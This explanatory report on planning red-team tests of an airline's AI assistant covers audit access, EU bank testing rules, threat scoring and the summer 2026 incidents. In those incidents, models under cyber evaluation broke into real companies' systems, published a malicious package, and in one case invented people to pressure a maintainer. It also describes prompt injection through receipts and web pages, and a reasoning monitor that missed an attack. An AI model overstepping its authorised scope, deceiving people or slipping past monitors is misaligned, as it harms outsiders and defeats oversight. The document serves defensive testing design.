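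Over the whole period, the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies. OpenAI doesn't say how long these fixes took, so the one-day repair of CAISI's findings may not be typical. Tests of the complete product also revealed configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

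According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but the institute's testers could continue because OpenAI had disabled bans for them.

OpenAI checked this part of its defences separately. For two days it sent the activity of its other red-teamers through its normal enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned all the active testers' accounts. This shows that the process could catch people openly testing the limits, but not how well it would catch someone who tried to hide.

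### An attacker's knowledge without an attacker's time

OpenAI also recruited outside testers who resembled particular kinds of attackers. Before release, sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety used the product through a version of its ordinary web interface. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided, after review, that its rules allowed the content.

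For a separate study, OpenAI hired contractors who had studied science or engineering but not biology, to represent novices. They took 60-minute quizzes on two dangerous biological agents, using either ChatGPT Agent or only search engines and similar resources. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT Agent and 37.8% without it.

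The contractors had the same level of knowledge as the novice in OpenAI's threat model, but much less time. The threat model assumes that causing serious harm would require persistent use of the model for weeks or months, and an hour of quiz questions cannot measure what a person might learn over that period. OpenAI also designed the study to detect only a large effect. The results are therefore some evidence that the agent does not quickly turn a novice into an expert, but they cannot rule out a smaller or slower benefit.

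### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more access than a customer has. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also cannot examine filters separately from the model. With white-box access, auditors can search for weaknesses more efficiently and retrain the model to reveal abilities that its safeguards hide.

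Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) later supported parts of their argument, warning that black-box results depend on which techniques the tester uses, which makes it hard to draw confident conclusions.

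One reply comes from mathbabe, a blogger and working auditor, who argues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an audit should decide whether a system harms people, and that whoever repairs the system should find the cause. The blogger's company uses records of how an algorithm treated real people, so it does not have to invent inputs. This works well for an algorithm that has already made thousands of decisions about patients, but less well for an attack that nobody has tried yet, because the records contain no examples of it.

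Another reply is that black-box tests best represent outside attackers, who don't have the weights either. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* supports this with research on websites that imitate real companies to steal passwords. In 100 pages that had apparently fooled an automated detector, attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Microsoft's team found that simple methods often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, mathematical attacks that require access to the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results reflect how a system would behave in practice, although it treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit.

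A weaker argument for black-box testing is that it is usually the only kind auditors have the access to do. *When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial models with web search and justifies its black-box threat model as realistic for auditors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access is often limited to an API and depends on the developer's consent. Limited access explains why many tests are black-box, but it gives no reason to think they are sufficient.

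The British tests of ChatGPT Agent support Casper and colleagues' view that greater access helps testers find flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that inside information made the work more efficient and helped the testers find failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. The testers could also switch off individual safeguards to study each part, which a customer cannot do. Extra access can also make up for a tester's lack of time, since a few specialists have to anticipate what thousands of strangers might try over several years.

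CAISI's findings are better evidence for testing the product that attackers use. The flaws were partly in conventional software, so a team with the model's weights but not the finished product would probably have missed them. But CAISI also had early access, and OpenAI does not explain how much that helped CAISI find the flaws.

The two cases do not show how much full white-box access would have added, because OpenAI does not report giving either team the model's weights. The teams also looked for different problems, so their results do not show which kind of access works better. But the British team's experience does show that black-box testing can miss things an auditor would want to know. It also shows why a flaw found with inside help is weak evidence of an ordinary attacker's chances.

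Casper and colleagues therefore seem right if an audit is meant to find as many serious weaknesses as possible. A black-box test is a more direct way for the airline to learn whether a stranger could obtain a passenger's itinerary in an afternoon. The airline could run that test first, then show another tester the system instructions and the booking tool's permissions and ask them to look for what the first team missed. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to disclose their access and methods, so the report should state what each tester knew and which protections were switched off.

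## Revising the threat model before testing starts: the European rules for banks

The airline's threat model describes the assistant as it was in mid-November, and the assistant may change before anyone attacks it. European banks have a formal procedure for keeping a threat model and a test consistent with each other. Their testers are not allowed to begin until outside specialists have researched the likely attackers and a public authority has approved the scenarios.

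The procedure comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer systems of financial firms, which has applied since January 2025. Under DORA, significant banks must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). In these tests, specialists imitate particular attackers against a bank's live systems, staff and procedures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

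The European Central Bank (ECB) hosts the centre that maintains the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for such tests. TIBER stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced a new edition that matches the legal rules. Only DORA and the delegated regulation are binding, as the ECB (2025) notes in a guide for banks, and they take precedence over the handbook.

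### Who does what in a bank's test

| Role | Who fills it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few of the bank's staff | Manage the test in secret, choose the scenarios, suspend the test if necessary |
| Threat intelligence provider | Outside specialists | Research the bank and its likely attackers, propose scenarios |
| Testers | Outside specialists, or the bank's own staff if the authority agrees | Write the test plan and carry out the attacks |
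| Blue team | The bank's defenders | Respond without knowing that the attack is a test |
| Test managers | Staff of the public authority | Follow every phase and check the main documents and any changes |

One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but it must keep the two groups separate, and the intelligence staff may not report to the testers.

### From notification to attack

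A test starts when the authority notifies the bank. The bank has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit a scope document, which its management board must approve. The scope document lists the bank's critical or important functions, the systems that support them, and preliminary "flags", which are objectives the testers will try to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment record.

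The intelligence provider then spends about four to six weeks on research. It looks for what an attacker could find, such as employees' passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, vulnerable software and revealing posts by staff. It also profiles the people who might attack the bank, including their motives, methods and the systems they would probably target. The report must state the period the research covers, so readers can judge how old the evidence is.

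The provider proposes scenarios based on this evidence, and the head of the control team selects at least three. The head considers the provider's recommendation, the test managers' comments, the testers' view of what is feasible, and the bank's size and risks. The report must include at least one scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. A single scenario, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may cover a threat that nobody has yet seen.

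Once the authority has approved the intelligence report, the testers take two or three weeks to write their plan. They describe each attacker, the expected route, the flags, and the techniques they may and may not use. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan before the attack begins.

Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers then have four weeks to report, and the defenders have ten weeks from the end of the attack to submit their own report. Both sides also replay the attack together within those ten weeks. After the authority has assessed both reports, the bank has up to eight weeks to produce its summary and repair plan. A bank that used all the time allowed for preparation and reporting would need about 14 months, even with the shortest active test.

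### How banks handle changes

The control team can revise the flags after reading the intelligence report. It should update its precautions at that point and again when the test plan is finished. The intelligence provider remains available during the attack in case the control team wants more research.

The testers don't have to follow their scenarios step by step. The ECB expects them to look for another route if one fails, as a real attacker would. But the head of the control team and the test managers must approve any change to the plan, including its timetable, scope, target systems and flags. This requirement keeps testers from switching to an easier objective halfway through.

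Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as a password or a description of an internal system. The testers and the control team plan these in advance, and extra ones need approval. The ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over a flag or disable a security control. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the British government's testers, but a bank's test is meant to show whether the defences work together, which it can't do if one is disabled.

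At the end, the testers report every leg-up and every deviation from the plan, along with the attack routes that failed. The bank's summary must also mention any significant deviation from the intelligence report.

### What carries over to a language model

The European Commission wrote these rules for financial institutions, and the regulation doesn't mention AI or language models. A bank's chatbot could still be included in a test if it supported a critical function, because the bank lists the systems behind each function whatever their type. The ECB also allows other sectors to use its framework.

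The clearest connection between bank supervision and AI so far is the threat from attackers who use AI. On 7 July 2026, the ECB told euro-zone banks to prepare plans against AI-enabled attacks by the end of October, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to draw up plans against AI attacks*. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) attributes this to new models that can find software flaws and write working attacks much faster. The ECB did not consider this a new category of risk, but a bank whose threat profiles assume slow attackers has good reason to revise them.

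No authority approves the airline's documents, and 12 weeks of attacks would be too long for one chatbot. The airline can still make someone other than the testers responsible for the threat model, require approval for changes, and report deviations. If it also applies the rule about scenarios, it will find that it has hypotheses about disclosure and false claims, but none about a loss of service. A stranger might flood the assistant with messages during a strike, when passengers need it most. The testers' daily message cap prevents them from trying this, so the airline's engineers would have to test it on a separate copy.

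### Five events that should reopen the threat model

The airline should agree in advance which events require a review. Otherwise, whoever notices a change has to decide whether it matters, often under pressure to start on time. At least five kinds of event qualify:

- A new model version may fix old weaknesses and introduce others, so the testers should recheck any hypothesis that relies on published attacks.
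- A new tool creates new routes to harm. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) let agents built with its Agents API operate a web browser, so a developer who adopts the feature has to consider hostile web pages.
- Changed safeguards can make an attack easier, harder or irrelevant. With Fable 5.1, for example, some former jailbreaks became ordinary use.
- A published incident can reveal a new method or change what attackers know. After the Claude Code exposure, testers could no longer assume that an attacker had never seen the code.
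- A policy change can alter what counts as failure. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision adjusted some default behaviour.

A review doesn't have to lead to a revision. If a release note concerns a feature the airline doesn't use, the team can record that and carry on.

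### How GPT-5.5 became more than one target

Products that use a model may diverge even though the model's name stays the same. Developers who call GPT-5.5 through the API get a dated version by default, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. In ChatGPT, the product has changed under the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reported that OpenAI was changing the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers and removing Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking.

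Some ChatGPT settings later moved to another model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained of getting no warning. A reply explained that GPT-5.6 Sol now powered the Medium, High and Extra High settings on eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 Instant remained the default for quick answers. A tester who ran tests before and after the switch and recorded only "ChatGPT, Medium" would have had results from two models under one label.

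Retirement can remove a model from one target and leave it available in another. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but kept it in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 July, more than four months later, as the shutdown date for gpt-5.1-chat-latest, one of the API versions.

How customers sign in can also affect which models they can use. In the Serbian version of its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from its programming agent Codex on 31 August for people who signed in with ChatGPT, but not for those who used an API key.

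Retiring GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT while keeping it in the API would have the same effect. A person with only a ChatGPT subscription would lose access to the model, but a developer with an API key could still attack it. A threat model for "GPT-5.5" would then have to specify the interface.

The change could also affect a test in progress. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* warns that existing conversations may move to a newer model when the old one retires. A test conversation that began before the retirement and ended after it might therefore contain replies from two models. The tester could continue through the API, but should treat the API as a new target with different permissions. ChatGPT's terms forbid extracting data with a program, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, whereas developers use the API to call models from programs.

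### The airline's 40 hours

Suppose the airline has paid for 40 hours of active testing. The team rates each hypothesis's likelihood from 0 to 1 and its impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two to get a score. Hypothesis i receives 40 × sᵢ/S hours, where sᵢ is its score and S is the sum of all the scores.

The initial scores are 2.4 for instructions hidden in receipts, 1.0 for exposure of bookings and 1.0 for false refund promises. They add up to 4.4, so receipts get 2.4/4.4 of the 40 hours, or about 21.8 hours.

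Before testing starts, the airline announces in its app's release notes that passengers can no longer upload files and that the assistant can now browse the web. The team adds a hypothesis that somebody will publish a web page with hidden instructions, and that the assistant will follow them when a passenger asks it to look something up. All the numbers in the table are illustrative guesses.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Hours before | Hours after |
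|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a receipt | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Exposure of a booking | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| False refund promise | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Instructions on a web page | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | – | 24.6 |

The receipt hypothesis should stay on file even though no testing hours are assigned to it. The airline may have removed the upload button without changing the server, which might still accept files from an old version of the app. Testers aren't permitted to probe for this, but an engineer can check.

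Browsing, like receipts, exposes the assistant to prompt injection, but the attacker no longer has to be a claimant with an airline account, since anyone can publish a web page. The victim may now be the honest passenger who asked the question.

### Why browsing needs new authorisation

The airline wrote its rules of engagement before the assistant could browse. A browsing assistant opens pages on other people's computers, and neither the airline nor Anthropic can authorise attacks on those. Hidden text on a page might also make the assistant fill in a form or follow a link to a site nobody had considered. In bank tests, the European Commission bans testers from adding out-of-scope systems without authorisation.

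The team therefore needs both approval from one of the people who signed the rules and Anthropic's written consent to the new method. The clause could permit two web pages on a domain the airline owns, each with a harmless planted instruction. Testers would not be allowed to direct the assistant to anyone else's site or plant text on a public forum, and they would stop if it opened an address outside the agreed list. If an outside company hosts the pages, its terms must allow them too.

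Before drafting this clause, the airline should find out who runs the browser. In the feature OpenAI added in September, the browser runs on OpenAI's servers, while the developer's application handles sign-in and permission to visit websites. If the airline's tool divides the work this way, the airline's engineers could restrict the test accounts to the two pages. The testers' report would have to mention this restriction, because passengers' accounts would not have it.

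Until the new permission arrives, the team can prepare the pages and test the other hypotheses. If it never arrives, the team should not reassign the 24.6 hours to refunds and bookings without disclosing it. The team should state in the report that browsing scored highest and that nobody tested it.

### How much the guesses matter

If the likelihood of a browsing attack is 0.4 instead of 0.8, its score halves to 1.6. Browsing then loses less than seven hours and still gets the most time, with 17.8 hours against 11.1 for each of the other two.

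The team may also have underestimated the effect of browsing on bookings, since a hostile page could contain instructions for the assistant to put a passenger's itinerary into a web request. If this doubles the likelihood of exposure from 0.2 to 0.4, the plan changes only somewhat, with 20.6 hours for browsing, 12.9 for bookings and 6.5 for refunds.

The meaning of the impact scale matters much more. The calculation treats an impact of 4 as twice as bad as an impact of 2. If each step instead meant ten times as much harm, the same ratings would give bookings about 28.5 hours, browsing 11.4 hours and refunds roughly four minutes. The team should therefore define the scale before scoring anything, perhaps by the number of passengers harmed or the cost to the airline.

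A high score also doesn't always show where testing is useful. An engineer might settle the bookings question in half an hour by showing that the tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. The saved hours could go to refunds, where the testers need many conversations to measure a rare mistake. It would be sensible to calculate several ways of splitting the hours, give every open hypothesis a minimum amount of time, and not rely on the exact decimals.

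### When to freeze the target and the threat model

The airline should freeze the assistant first and then the threat model, because a threat model written for a changing assistant may be wrong before the testers can use it.

Specifying an exact model version helps, but the filters and policy pages can still change. Browsing also adds the rest of the web to the assistant's input, which nobody can freeze. The two agreed pages at least give the testers some web content that stays the same.

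The model's retirement date also limits the choice. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If the assistant still runs on that model, testing in the last week of November would give the airline findings about a model it was about to lose. The airline would do better to replace the model before testing starts.

The threat model needs to be frozen late enough to stay current but early enough to leave time to prepare test pages and obtain permission. In a bank's test, at least 14 weeks pass between the approval of the intelligence report and the end of the attack, if the testers take two weeks to write their plan. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart, so a new version could easily come out during a language-model test on the banks' timetable. For a 40-hour test, the airline could freeze the threat model on the last working day before the attack.

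The change log below continues the invented example.

| Date | Change and evidence | Decision | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | App notes say uploads have ended; an engineer confirms that the server rejects files | Close the receipt hypothesis | Head of claims |
| 17 November | App notes say the assistant can browse | Add a hypothesis with a score of 3.2; no active testing yet | Airline's contact person |
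| 24 November | Engineers replace the model | Collect new baseline replies; start the attack on 30 November | Airline's contact person |
| 26 November | The airline and Anthropic accept the browsing clause | Allow tests on two pages | Senior manager who signed the rules |
| 27 November | No further changes | Freeze the threat model and its scores | Airline's contact person |
| 2 December | A newspaper reports that another company's chatbot misstated its refund rules | No revision, because the refund hypothesis covers this | Airline's contact person |

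The last entry shows that somebody considered the news and had a reason not to change the plan. The contact person should keep the exact model names in a separate copy that the testers don't see.

The team may still need to revise the threat model after freezing it. If the airline adds another tool on 3 December, the team should suspend the affected tests, review the threat model and get approval for any revision. It should also use the comparisons of saved replies described earlier to check for unannounced changes.

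### Revising to fit the expected findings

A team that can revise its threat model can also make it fit the results it expects. Suppose a tester tries the browsing tool informally and sees it follow a hidden instruction. If the team then raises the browsing score, spends most of its hours on browsing and reports several failures, the threat model will seem to have predicted them, even though the first failure determined the score. The test would still find a real weakness, but the airline would learn little about whether the team had judged the other threats correctly.

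The client has the opposite temptation. An airline that has just launched its browsing tool might argue that hostile pages are unlikely, or that the tool needs another month before anyone tests it. Either argument could be true, so the log should record who made it and the evidence for it.

The banking rules reduce both problems but don't remove them. The testers can't write the intelligence report, and they only advise on the scenarios. The bank's control team chooses them, and the bank also pays the intelligence provider, so it could prefer scenarios that its defenders will probably survive. The authority's approval makes this harder, as does the requirement to develop scenarios for the attackers with the highest threat scores.

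The airline could ask someone outside the attack team to set the scores before active testing begins. Later revisions should cite one of the agreed events and show the old score beside the new one. The report should include unexpected failures, but under a separate heading from the failures the team was looking for. The team could also reserve a few of its 40 hours for ideas outside the threat model, much as a bank may include one speculative scenario, so that testers have time to follow up a surprise without rewriting the plan to justify it.

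## When the test environment was not what the rules said: the incidents of summer 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 happened in evaluations where language models acted as the attackers, not in black-box tests of a customer product. To measure how well the models could hack, AI developers and outside evaluators gave them tools, removed some safeguards and set them capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

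The incidents are still relevant to the airline's rules because its assistant also has tools. When a tester gets a chatbot to write something offensive, usually only the tester reads it, but a test that gets the assistant to open a web page or fill in a form may affect someone who never agreed to it. Rules of engagement should prevent this, though they work only if the parties understand the test environment correctly.

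### Anthropic's three incidents and a fourth

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an evaluation its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, spread across three incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

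The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. In fact the environment, which belonged to the security firm Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

The most serious incident spanned four runs, in which Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, Claude broke into the application of a company unrelated to the exercise.

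Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its report.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Since Anthropic used its own model for the review, METR's separate investigation will be a useful check.

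In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, partly because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. The company now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements. When researchers reran parts of the software-package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the four-run incident, continued much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented some of the damage, but not reliably.

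### The OpenAI test at Irregular

Irregular's environment had the same fault when the firm tested OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

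Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm normally checks whether an invented company name belongs to anyone. The check missed this domain because few people knew of it. The instructions also gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs the models stayed there, but giving a model those addresses doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. Irregular had examined its logs after working with one customer and found that the problem affected others. It disabled the evaluation, made sure the affected outsiders were told, and said it would recheck names before each run. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

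Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of how far the fault extended. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. This may be because Irregular concentrates on the matching name. The difference matters to a customer checking whether its own tests were affected, because a badly chosen name in one scenario is a different problem from an open connection in several. The Record reported criticism of Irregular's post and contrasted the post with the British institute's report, which had named the models and given the number of incidents and when staff detected them.

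### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed the simulated networks the models could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify what they could do on the internet. AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

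AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

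An error in the prompt made some runs harder by leading the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This only partly explains why agents broke the rules, since they also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers through general security monitoring, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

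AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why the counts are not rates

The published numbers work out to about 1 affected run in 23,500 at Anthropic and 1 in 12 at AISI. This difference doesn't show that AISI's evaluations were about 1,900 times as dangerous.

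Anthropic counted incidents in which Claude got into somebody's real systems, while AISI counted individual actions outside the scope, including failed attempts and accounts that an agent registered with outside companies. Under Anthropic's definition, most of AISI's 19 actions might not have counted.

AISI and Anthropic also divide by different kinds of totals. AISI repeated one difficult exercise with internet access turned on, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many evaluations and were the ones its first search happened to find. If Anthropic divided its seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, its rate would fall by a factor of nearly 3,000 without any improvement in safety.

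AISI's figure also depends on which models it chose. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected (about 21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of its runs at Irregular, so its rate can't be compared with AISI's.

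### Checking the environment and the names

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise has a permitted solution. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

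The airline can't isolate its assistant in this way because it wants to test the live service, but it can verify the restrictions it has promised. Before testing begins, an engineer could use a test account to ask the assistant to open a page on the airline's domain other than the two agreed ones, then check the web server's log for a visit. The log is better evidence than the assistant's reply, which can be a false claim that the assistant couldn't open the page.

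The same applies to monitoring during the test. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Hacking exercises are also difficult to monitor because, as Irregular points out, permitted attacks set off the same alarms as forbidden ones. The airline's task is easier to monitor, because any visit to an address outside its short list is a reason to stop.

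If the testers use a language model to write their attacks, its prompt should contain the limits from the rules of engagement. Whoever operates the model is probably still responsible for which systems it reaches. But *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's guidance of 12 November, warns that written limits aren't enough. In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

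The rules need a separate clause on fictional names. A test page might mention an invented hotel, and the assistant might then look for it online and find a real one. Testers can avoid this by using names on a domain the airline owns. Internet standards also reserve a few endings, such as .test, that nobody can register, although an address ending in .test may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Testers need to check any other invented name on the day of the test, because somebody may have registered it since the last check.

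### Records, and faults that come to light later

OpenAI learned of its incident because another company had reviewed its own tests. The airline could be in the same position if it hires a testing firm that uses one attack program for many clients. An ordinary incident clause would cover harm during the airline's test but might not require the firm to tell the airline about a fault it discovered months later while working for another client.

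A columnist in SC Media proposes contract terms for this situation. The testing firm would have to tell a customer about any serious defect in a configuration or shared service that the customer's runs had used, no matter whose test revealed it. The customer could also ask the firm to check which of the customer's past runs were affected. These are not standard terms, but they closely fit what happened at Irregular.

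The firm can do this only if it keeps records. The commentary recommends recording, for each run, the date, the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and a reference to the stored evidence. The airline's rules already require a record of the assistant's configuration. These entries would also cover the testers' own equipment, where the trouble started in Irregular's case.

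Keeping records conflicts with deleting sensitive data promptly. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted the transcripts after 90 days. The airline could delete the conversations on the agreed date but keep the run records and a list of the outside addresses the assistant opened. It could then tell whether a test had reached a stranger's website, though not everything that happened there.

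### Telling people outside the test

When AISI published its report, *Policy Pulse* asked who is responsible for telling a software maintainer that an evaluation agent has targeted them. AISI and GitHub told the maintainer in that case, but the question has no general answer, so the rules should say who is responsible. For the airline's assistant, the sensible choice is the airline, because its assistant took the action and the airline can say what it did. The testers would stop, preserve the logs and call the airline's contact person. They should not investigate the outsider's system to see how much damage they caused.

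The clause should set a deadline for notice, perhaps one working day from discovery, and allow notice before the investigation is finished. It should also override the confidentiality terms, or the airline's lawyers may spend that day deciding whether notice is allowed. If the affected person can't be found, the website's host may be able to pass on a message.

US government guidance offers little help here. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. Following an executive order on terminology, they call these "super intelligence" agents. The practices include strict lists of permitted network addresses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also ask operators to check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before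 restarting an agent, and to share details with the public early where appropriate.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects that the practices address organisations that train or evaluate agents but neglect the outsiders those agents affect. He writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

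The agencies' definition of an incident also omits the airline's main worry. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition covers only "uninstructed" actions and treats anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. If hidden text on a test page made the assistant submit a form on a stranger's website, the agencies would not count it as this kind of incident, even though the stranger would be affected. The airline's duty to give notice should therefore depend on whether the test reached an outsider, whatever the cause. The agencies' idea of a near-miss is more useful, because the airline could apply it by recording each time the assistant tries to open a forbidden address and is blocked.

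There may be no legal duty to report such an event. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover the OpenAI incidents then in the news. OpenAI was preparing a voluntary reporting framework. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may still apply to the airline.

### What a small team can afford

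Much of the new guidance is for organisations that run more dangerous tests and have more staff than the airline. Anthropic's practices do not apply to customers using models with their safeguards in place. The Australian guidance lists small businesses among its readers, but it concerns higher-risk testing and does not cover live services. The airline can therefore choose what suits a 40-hour test. The hours below are rough guesses that assume the team does its 24.6 hours of browsing tests on four days.

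| Clause | Work for the airline and its testers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Verified restrictions | Half an hour on each browsing day to request a forbidden page and read the server log | 2 |
| Reserved names | Choose names on the airline's domain and check any others | 1 |
| Configuration records | Fill in one line of a spreadsheet for each session | 1 |
| Notice to outsiders | Agree who gives notice, prepare a short message and list contacts | 2 |
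| Faults found later | Negotiate the clause and decide how long to keep records | 2 |

The eight-hour total is a fifth of the time set aside for attacks. Spreading the browsing tests over ten days would add three hours, so they are worth grouping. The airline needs an automated monitor if a program runs overnight, but not if people type the messages and watch the replies.

The clause on later faults could be the hardest to get, since a small testing firm may not track which version of its software each client used. Large AI developers can insist on an answer from their evaluators, and the SC Media commentary argues that a contractual right would let smaller customers do the same. If the firm refuses the clause, the airline should at least keep its own copy of the run records, so that it can check them if it hears about a fault from another client or the press.

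A team that can't spare eight hours should drop tools from the test before it drops checks. Testing refunds and bookings through the invented accounts needs little of this checking, because those tests shouldn't reach anyone outside the airline and its provider. The browsing tests can wait until an engineer is free to read the log.
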